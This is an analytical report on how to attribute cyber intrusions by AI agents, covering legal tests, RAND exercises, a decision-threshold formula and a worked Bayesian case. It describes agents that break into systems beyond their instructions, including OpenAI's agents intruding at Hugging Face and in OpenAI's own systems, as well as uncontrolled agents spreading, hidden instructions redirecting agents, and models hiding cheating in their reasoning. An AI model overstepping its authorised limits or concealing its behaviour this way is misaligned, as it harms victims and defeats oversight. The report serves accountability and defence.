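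Australia never explicitly stated a standard of proof, although its former cyber ambassador suggested that it aimed for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" before accusing anyone. ODNI's guide to attribution uses the same phrase to define high confidence, and "clear and convincing" to define moderate confidence. Courts also use these standards, but there the accused can challenge the evidence, and a judge or jury decides whether it meets the standard. When a government accuses another state in a press release, it makes that decision itself.

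Governments may hold evidence back because publishing it can reveal how they got it and help the intruder avoid detection next time. Publishing strong evidence once may also lead people to expect it every time. The United States has increasingly released technical advisories alongside its accusations, which lets defenders look for the same traces. But Rupp and Paulus point out that such details can tie an operation to a known group without tying the group to a state. The published evidence therefore tends to support the link to the group, which outsiders could most easily check anyway.

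Some governments report that others have attributed an attack to a state instead of naming the state themselves. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies warned about a group called Kimsuky. They did not call it North Korean, but they noted in a footnote that security experts regularly link it to North Korean intelligence. The United States had openly made that link two and a half years earlier.

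All four countries in the study are allies, and two-thirds of the statements are American, so other governments may behave differently. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency", under which governments explain their reasoning but can still keep some information secret.

### What the law requires

International law does not clearly require a government to publish its evidence. According to Rupp and Paulus, several states have said they see no such duty. The United States took this position in 2021, but added that accusations should, wherever feasible, include enough evidence for others to check them. In a 2015 report, a UN group of government experts wrote that accusations that a state committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The report is not binding. It also does not specify how much evidence is enough or who has to see it, so a government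 that briefs its allies in secret could claim to have complied.

Other rules determine when a state is responsible for an intrusion. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) discusses the rule on private people for cyber operations. Suppose the data broker's client was a foreign ministry instead of a freight company. If an official told Marek to steal the list, the ministry's government is responsible for the theft. The government probably isn't responsible if the ministry only paid for his server and was pleased with the result. The International Court of Justice has held that financing and equipping a group is not enough by itself, and that the state must have had effective control of the operation.

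Tracing an intrusion to a government's computers is not enough either. In the Tallinn Manual, an influential guide cited by Malik and colleagues, legal experts call this "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming the state. An intruder may have taken over the computers, as OpenAI's agents took over a machine that somebody else had rented.

### Do the legal tests fit an autonomous agent?

Lawyers disagree about how much AI agents change the legal issues. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* finds that the core issues are the same as for other cyber operations, although autonomy makes them more complicated and unintended effects more likely. This seems right for agents that a state runs itself. One scholar has suggested that a state could make an AI system one of its official organs. Verfassungsblog (2024) doubts this, but says that a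 state may be responsible through the people who deploy and use the system. A state is already responsible for officials who exceed their orders, so it would struggle to escape responsibility by saying that its officials' agent did more than they intended.

Private operators are harder to fit into these rules. If the ministry asked Marek for published prices and his agent stole confidential ones, neither the ministry nor Marek ordered the theft. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a test based on causation instead. Under this test, responsibility depends on whether the harm would have happened without the conduct in question, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough. Marek's request did lead to the theft, but few people would expect a request for published prices to end in a break-in. That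 may change, because every well-known case of an agent breaking into something makes the next one more foreseeable. Operators who say they never imagined a break-in therefore have a weaker excuse after July 2026 than before.

In war, civilians lose their legal protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. One test of direct participation is whether a person's act caused harm in a single step. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this test assumes people make the important decisions. Under the test, a civilian who gives AI agents a broad goal and leaves them to plan and carry out attacks would count as an indirect participant, like a scientist or a weapons maker. It is also unclear when such a person's participation ends if the agents keep working after the person stops.

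The paper suggests rating how specific the goal was on a five-level scale. Telling an agent to shut down one named server is much more specific than telling it to help win the war. This approach is sensible, and investigators could apply it to Marek too. But they would need a record of the goal, and the paper notes that existing AI governance tools do not log how specific it was.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes an accountability vacuum, because rules for online platforms exclude states and the laws of war assume human operators. "Vacuum" is too strong when a state deploys an agent on purpose, since the people who deployed it can still be held responsible. Even when humans carry out an attack, investigators often fail to find the person who ordered it. Malik and colleagues cite a Chinese operation in which an American advisory identified the actor,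 but no public record shows who authorised the operation.

National courts have not settled the matter either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a British legal statement from July 2026 on liability for harm caused by AI. The statement left open how liability works when an agent acts autonomously over many steps, or when several AI systems contribute to the damage.

*Law at the Speed of AI* also discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trading software. Most of the judges asked what the programmer had known, because the software followed the programmer's rules. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable person would have thought of the trades. The paper suggests that the dissent may hold up better as systems become more capable. That is plausible, because an agent's programmer may never have thought about the act that caused the harm.

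### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

A government may have to respond before it knows which of these rules applies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. A total of 50 participants, about a third of them current or former government officials, played senior American officials advising the president.

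In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the organisers revealed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world for unknown reasons.

The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

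| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

The United States could hardly prepare to confront China and ask for its help at the same time, so a week spent acting on the wrong answer might have made the right response impossible. Participants in all four groups wanted faster ways to attribute attacks that use AI. They also wanted to know who owned an agent and whether it had attacked by accident.

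Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening critical infrastructure's defences, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. But they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so officials may be most tempted to act drastically when they have little information.

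The exercise can't show how well a government would attribute such an attack, because the organisers supplied the answer. They also wrote the scenario to explore loss of control over AI. The conflict between the responses is still a convincing result, because it would exist whoever took part.

In another set of RAND exercises, senior German, Dutch and French officials faced criminals misusing a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating whether they had a crisis. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a stronger response. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks, and in the scenario the state had funded that developer.

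### Matching the action to the evidence

One way to set such triggers is to compare the harm of acting against the wrong party with the harm of failing to act against the right one. Call these harms W and F, and let p be the probability that the suspect is responsible. Acting does less harm on average when:

p > W / (W + F)

Suppose Marek's agent may still be copying files, and the model provider could suspend its access overnight. If Marek is innocent, suspension costs him €500 of work. If the agent is the thief and the provider does nothing, the freight company loses another €4,500. The provider should suspend the agent if the probability that it is the thief is above 10 percent. The threshold for publicly calling Marek a thief is 90 percent, because he might lose €90,000 in contracts if he is innocent, while staying silent if he is guilty might cost future victims €10,000. Investigators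 who put the probability of guilt at 65 percent should therefore support the suspension but not publish his name.

Being able to reverse an action limits W. The provider can restore Marek's access in the morning, so a mistake would leave him without it for one night. But if the police accuse him and later withdraw the accusation, some of his clients will never hear that it was withdrawn.

Different actions also require answers to different questions. To suspend an agent, a provider only has to know which account is causing the harm. Suspension helps whether Marek ordered the theft, the agent acted uninstructed or someone stole his password, but a prosecutor has to know which of these happened.

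| Action | What investigators need to know | Can they undo a mistake? | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen defences, cancel stolen credentials | How the intruder got in | Easily | No attribution |
| Suspend an agent's access | Which agent or account is causing the harm | Usually within hours | Reasonable suspicion |
| Question the operator privately | Who may have run the agent | Mostly, but a guilty operator may destroy evidence | A plausible link |
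| Accuse someone publicly | Who was responsible, and for what | Only partly | Very likely, with at least moderate confidence |
| Impose sanctions | Which state or organisation to hold responsible | They can lift the sanctions but not repay every loss | Very likely, with high confidence |
| Use force | Whether a state is responsible and whether force is lawful | No | Almost certain, with high confidence |

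No treaty sets these minimums, and people who weigh the harms differently would choose different ones. A suspension can also be more serious than it looks. If the agent schedules ambulances, suspending it for a night could lead to deaths.

In the table, sanctions and force require high confidence because one more check, such as a phone call, can overturn a judgement based on thin evidence. A government should make that check before it does anything permanent. A provider can suspend an account first and check afterwards, because it can restore the account.

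A weakness of the formula is that whoever decides may not suffer the consequences of a mistake. A provider loses little by suspending an innocent customer, and a government may gain votes by blaming a rival state, so both will be tempted to underestimate W. Criminal courts deal with this by deliberately making conviction difficult, even though this lets some guilty people go free.

### The cost of waiting

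One objection to waiting for high confidence is that agents will act before investigators finish. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to shorten preparations that now take human intruders months. They also cite Palo Alto Networks' finding that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 took data out four times as quickly as a year earlier. At Hugging Face, the intrusion was over in days, and a week passed before anyone connected it with OpenAI. A government that required high confidence before doing anything would not have acted until the intrusion was over.

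Fast damage is a good reason to stop an agent early, because in the formula it increases F, which lowers the threshold for any action that would prevent the damage. It is a much weaker reason to blame someone early. Sanctions can still punish a state a month later, and even same-day sanctions won't stop an agent that is already copying files. Governments should therefore contain the agent quickly and take longer to decide whom to punish.

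The distinction no longer holds if force is the only way to stop an attack. Some of RAND's participants considered using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the uncontrolled agents. If the agents were running in a foreign data centre and shutting down hospitals, either waiting or striking could be catastrophic, and the formula would help little because nobody could estimate p well.

Governments can make that situation less likely by preparing other ways to stop an agent. RAND's participants wanted a private channel to China for discussing an uncontrolled agent. If a government can ask for a data centre to be disconnected and expect an answer, it has less reason to consider bombing the site.

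Low thresholds also help impersonators. If a provider suspends agents on suspicion alone, a competitor could get Marek's agent suspended by making it look dangerous. Providers would need to review suspensions quickly, preferably with reviewers who did not make the original decision.

### Who should do the attributing?

When an AI agent causes harm, the party with the best evidence may also have the most to lose from the attribution. Every possible investigator faces this problem or a related one.

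| Investigator | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State | Secret intelligence and legal powers | Political interests, and evidence it won't publish |
| Threat-intelligence firm | Data from many victims | Commercial interests and ties to governments |
| Independent international body | Could publish its evidence | No power to demand a provider's records |
| Exchange among providers | Could combine several providers' records | Members might have to investigate themselves |
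| Outside researchers invited by a company | Direct access to its records | The company sets the terms |

Davis and colleagues proposed the independent body in 2017 and called it the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. It would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations. Small teams, often fewer than ten people, would investigate major incidents, and other members would look for flaws in their conclusions. The consortium would publish its evidence but leave any punishment to others.

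States could volunteer information to the consortium but not join it. Davis and colleagues feared that states would shape the findings to suit themselves and steer the consortium away from their own operations. They were also wary of relying on a single firm, which may have a financial reason to reach a conclusion before the evidence supports it. Their examples of firms with awkward connections included FireEye, which the CIA's investment fund had partly financed.

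Davis and colleagues accept that the consortium would fail in cases that depend on secret intelligence. It could also fail in cases involving AI agents. It would work with victims who asked for help, but Hugging Face could not have given it OpenAI's records, so the consortium would probably have been unable to name the intruder.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which model providers and cloud companies would share warning signs. This could reveal an operation that an intruder had split among several providers. The proposal is based on the Global Signal Exchange, an anti-fraud body that Google launched in 2024, whose members' shared signals have grown from 40 million to more than 700 million. The proposed exchange would mainly detect and disrupt agents, which suits actions near the top of the table above. It would be less suitable for deciding whom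 to blame, because its members would be competitors, one of them might be the culprit, and it would have little information about an agent running on private hardware.

METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, what it planned to fix, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. So they could explain what the agents had done at Hugging Face, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have discovered it sooner.

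OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

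OpenAI was generous in some ways. It had planned a two-day visit, but when the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more. But the researchers write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and it is to their credit that they disclosed this. Any investigator who needs an invitation would face the same problem, because a company may refuse further investigations after an embarrassing report.

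After a serious incident, a government could give an outside team a legal right to examine a provider's records, much as air-accident investigators can examine wreckage without the airline's permission. The government would still decide on sanctions. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers, which would put less pressure on them but could be done sooner. Neither approach would help much if the government itself ran the agent, because only another part of the same state, such as a court or a parliament, could then give investigators the access they need.

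## What would a sound attribution statement about an AI agent contain?

Investigators reporting on an incident involving an AI agent may have strong evidence of who ran the agent but weak evidence of what that operator told it to do. A single overall verdict would then mislead readers. A hypothetical case shows how investigators can report the findings separately.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case with made-up figures, a logistics firm discovers that someone copied its customer records overnight. The traces point to an AI agent run by a competitor, company F, which says it asked the agent only to compare published delivery times. Because F would gain from the records, investigators start with a probability of 0.5 that F ordered the theft, 0.2 that its agent acted uninstructed, and 0.3 that an impersonator framed F.

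They then collect four items of evidence, and ask how probable each item would be if each explanation were true.

The intruder behaved like an agent, responding sensibly to unexpected errors faster than a person could read them. F's agent would probably do this whether or not F had ordered the theft (0.9). An impersonator might have worked partly by hand (0.6).

F's credentials were on a relay, a hacked computer that the intruder worked through. A company that ordered a theft might have taken care not to leave them there (0.5), while an agent acting without instructions would probably have been less careful (0.7). An impersonator would have wanted to plant them but might not have had them (0.6).

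The model provider's logs match F's account and office network. To find the match, the logistics firm gave the provider an unusual customer reference that the intruder had read, and the time it was on the intruder's screen. Chocron and colleagues propose this kind of search, in which the provider looks for a distinctive piece of text in a narrow period of its own logs, without showing anyone its other customers' requests. An agent's software may reword text before sending it, so a match is not certain even if F's agent was responsible (0.8). An impersonator would have needed access to both F's account and its network (0.05).

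Finally, F's task log never mentions the logistics firm. The probability of that omission is 0.2 if F was ordered to rob the firm, since the order would probably have named it. It is 0.9 if F was given an innocent task, which probably would not have named the firm. It is 0.5 if someone impersonated F, since an impersonator who could reach the log might have planted an order there.

| | F ordered it | F's agent acted uninstructed | An impersonator framed F |
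|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent-like behaviour | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| F's credentials on the relay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Product after two items | 0.225 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| **Probability after two items** | **49%** | **27%** | **24%** |
| Provider's logs match F | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Task log never mentions the victim | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product after four items | 0.0360 | 0.0907 | 0.0027 |
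| **Probability after four items** | **28%** | **70%** | **2%** |

The investigators multiply the figures in each column, then divide each product by the sum of all three. After two items, the product for "F ordered it" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The three products add up to 0.459, so the probability that F ordered it is 0.225 divided by 0.459, or 49 percent. The first two items hardly change the probabilities, but after all four, uninstructed action looks likely.

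To see which items did the work, it helps to compare two explanations at a time. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes tests at the CIA that used the formula:

R = P × L

P is the odds of one explanation against another before a new item of evidence is considered. L is how many times as probable the item is under the first explanation as under the second, and R is the revised odds. The odds that the agent acted without instruction rather than on an order start at 0.2 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. The four items multiply these odds by 1, 1.4, 1 and 4.5, which gives about 2.5.

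The provider's logs are excellent evidence against an impersonator, but they don't change these odds because they don't show whether F gave the order. Most of the change in the odds comes from the task log, which F itself kept and handed over.

### How much the 70 percent depends on

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column adds the first two explanations together, because F's agent took the records in both.

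| Change | F ordered it | Uninstructed | Impersonator | F's agent, ordered or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 70% | 2% | 98% |
| F could have doctored its task log (0.8 instead of 0.2 under "ordered") | 61% | 38% | 1% | 99% |
| A thief could have worked through F's network (0.5 instead of 0.05) | 23% | 59% | 18% | 82% |
| Investigators count the task log twice | 8% | 91% | 1% | 99% |
| Start from 0.65, 0.05 and 0.3 | 65% | 31% | 4% | 96% |
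| Start from equal probabilities | 13% | 85% | 2% | 98% |

If F could have doctored the log, an order becomes the more probable explanation, because a guilty F would probably produce a clean log too and the log is no longer much evidence of innocence. This holds whenever investigators think a guilty F would produce such a log more than about half the time. If they think there is an even chance that F could have doctored it, they can average the two probabilities of a clean log from a guilty F, 0.2 and 0.8, to get 0.5. An order and uninstructed action are then each about 49 percent likely.

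The possibility of a thief inside F's network matters less for the question of orders, but it raises the chance of an impersonator from 2 to 18 percent. The credentials on the relay make this possibility harder to dismiss. If an impersonator put them there, that person had already stolen something from F and might well have stolen its provider account at the same time, so 0.05 would be too low. Zlotnick calls this problem nonindependence, meaning that the weight of one item of evidence can depend on the items before it.

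Investigators can also count the same fact twice when items are related. Suppose F also hands over a summary of the night's work, which its agent wrote from the task log. The summary doesn't mention the logistics firm either, but that's to be expected, since the log doesn't. Treating the summary as a fifth item would raise the probability of uninstructed action from 70 to 91 percent without adding any new information. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* notes that a single item can provide several kinds of evidence. For example, a certificate used to sign a program is a clue to both the program and the certificate's owner.

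The starting probabilities are also open to dispute, especially because nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents do such things uninstructed. *ARCANE* (2026), a framework for recognising the same attacker across several campaigns, starts by giving every suspect an equal probability. Equal probabilities aren't neutral, because the result depends on how investigators divide up the explanations. If they listed an outside imitator and a thief in F's network separately, impersonators would start with half the total probability instead of a third.

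All these inputs are judgements, and Zlotnick reports a common criticism of the method, that two competent analysts could choose different ones. The reply is that analysts who avoid numbers disagree just as much, but less visibly. That reply is persuasive here because two analysts who reach 70 and 38 percent can see that they disagree only about whether F could have doctored its log, and they can check that.

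Zlotnick also warns that what analysts already believe affects whether they think a report is true. An analyst who suspects F will readily assume that F doctored the log, and will then treat the result as confirmation. Investigators can reduce this risk by writing down, before they read the log, how much they would trust it.

### A draft statement

In the table's last column, the probability for F's agent is at least 82 percent, while the probability that F gave the order ranges from 8 to 65 percent. A statement should therefore report these as separate findings and explain the evidence for each. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that AI companies' public alerts often don't explain their evidence. They point out that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 did not explain how the company measured the AI's 80 to 90 percent share of the work, or whether that figure counted the human effort to prepare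 the attack.

The investigators in the invented case might write:

> Company F's AI agent very likely copied the logistics firm's customer records on the night of 2 March, but we do not know whether F told it to. The logistics firm, which competes with F, is paying for our work. This statement uses evidence we received by 20 March. On 9 March we called it likely that F's agent was involved, and we have raised that judgement because the model provider has since searched its logs. We have moderate confidence in each of the following judgements except the fourth, in which we have low confidence. First, an AI agent very likely did most of the work, though a person may have typed the first few commands. The logistics firm's logs, our source, show sensible responses to unusual errors in less time than a person would need to read them. The firm may prefer to say that an advanced agent beat its defences.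 We rejected an ordinary script because nobody could easily have predicted those errors, but evidence that someone had prepared the responses in advance would change our judgement. Second, the agent very likely used version 3 of Model M. Our only source is the model's provider, which found a customer reference from the stolen records in requests to that version. The provider has a commercial interest in its model's reputation, but this finding does not help it. The match led us to reject a rival model with a similar writing style. Records from a second provider could show that the agent used several models, and we have not identified the harness. Third, F very likely ran the agent. The provider matched the requests to F's account and office network, and we found F's credentials on the relay. One theft from F could explain both, so we do not treat them as fully independent. Our client would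 benefit from this finding. We rejected the possibility that another of the provider's customers ran the agent from its own account, but signs of an intruder in F's network would make us less sure. Fourth, there is a roughly even chance that F ordered the theft. Our only source for the agent's task is F's own log, which never mentions the logistics firm. F has an obvious interest in what the log contains, and we do not know whether F could have altered it. We have not rejected either explanation. If the provider's copy of the requests contains the same task, we will judge it likely that the agent acted uninstructed. If it contains an order to take the records, we will judge it almost certain that F ordered the theft. We have also not ruled out that a stranger's hidden instructions redirected the agent. Fifth, it is very unlikely that someone else took the records and made the theft look like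 F's work. This judgement rests mainly on the provider's logs, and F would benefit if we were wrong. We rejected an outsider who merely imitated F, but not a thief working from inside F's network, which only F's staff have examined. An outside examination could change our judgement in either direction.

The likelihoods come from the tables and are stated in the terms of the American scale. The result is 98 percent on the original figures and 82 percent if a thief could have used F's network, so "very likely" (80 to 95 percent) is a cautious description.

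The fourth finding is "roughly even" because there is an even chance that F could have doctored its log, and the statement specifies the check that would settle the matter. Without such a basis, the answer could be a way to avoid the question. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and investigators who always answered "roughly even" would be of little use. Low confidence is also the right grade under the definitions Sophos uses, which associate it with significant gaps in information and a high potential for deception.

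ODNI's *ICD 206* requires analysts to cite a source whenever a judgement, an alternative explanation or a confidence level depends on one. With these citations, readers can easily see that the draft's second, third and fifth findings all rely on the provider's logs, so a mistake in the provider's search would weaken all three. Readers who saw only the conclusions might think the three findings supported one another.

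Stating the findings separately also helps whoever chooses a response, because the third could justify suspending the agent but the fourth could not support a public accusation.

### Records that could settle the fourth finding

The provider's copy of the requests is the most useful missing record. Investigators would also want the agent's complete instructions, its memory and the messages it exchanged with other agents, in case F gave the order through another account.

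Even if investigators established that the agent acted without instructions, they would still need to explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of such incidents into three groups and links each group to the records that would test for it. System factors include the model's training and faults in the harness. Contextual factors include an unclear task or hidden instructions on a web page. Cognitive errors include misunderstanding a request.

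F's agent might have misread "compare delivery times" as permission to look anywhere, or it might have followed an instruction on a web page to copy the records. The agent's written reasoning and the text of every page it read could help distinguish these explanations. But the reasoning may be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour.

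Investigators may not have long to collect these records. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what reports of security incidents involving agents should contain. They note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that someone may tamper with an agent so gradually that nobody notices within that time. The Act also does not specify that logs must record an agent's tool use, changes to its memory or the tasks it delegates.

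Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, so that investigators can detect tampering. They focus on attacks against agents, but the same record would help in F's case, because a stranger could have planted an instruction in the agent's memory weeks before the theft. They also warn that the clocks on different systems may not match. If the provider's clock were ten minutes behind the logistics firm's, investigators searching a five-minute period could miss the right requests and wrongly clear F.

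### The six detection questions

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six basic questions that methods for detecting agents must ultimately answer. The draft answers some of them better than others.

| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Which activity is agentic, and which is human-directed? | The first finding covers the agent's share of the work, and the fourth covers direction |
| Is the agent within its authorised boundaries? | Missing |
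| Is its behaviour malicious? | Only indirectly, through the fourth finding |
| What kind of attack is it, and which models and components does it use? | The model, but not the harness or the methods |
| Is it an isolated incident or part of a campaign? | Missing |
| Who is responsible, and under whose authority is the agent acting? | The third and fourth findings |

An attribution statement needs one finding on whether an act was agentic and another on whether it was human-directed. The first question is worded as a choice between the two, but the theft was both if F ordered it.

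"Malicious" is also difficult to apply to an agent. Chocron and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional harm by what the operator wanted, and the draft does the same. This leaves out an agent that knowingly does something harmful on its own, so investigators with evidence of that should report it separately.

The list has no question about how sure the investigators are, and no separate question about impersonation, although "who is responsible?" could include it. Leaving these out is reasonable in a list about detection, since a defender who urgently needs to stop an intruder can address both later, but it would be a serious omission in a statement that names a company.

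Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a separate standard for security alerts. Each alert would describe the attack's methods, the exact version of the model and the software directing the model. The logistics firm could publish such an alert as soon as it knew how the intruder worked, without waiting to find out whether F gave the order.

The two missing answers belong in the attribution statement, because both affect what readers will think of F. The investigators could add:

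> 6. F says it allowed the agent to visit only public websites. We have not confirmed this, and F has an interest in saying so. The agent's settings on the night of the theft would show what F allowed it to do. The logistics firm had not authorised anyone outside the company to open its customer records.
>
> 7. We have found no other victims, but we have low confidence that there were none. We have asked only one provider, and it searched only for our client's data. A search of all requests from F's account that week could reveal more victims.
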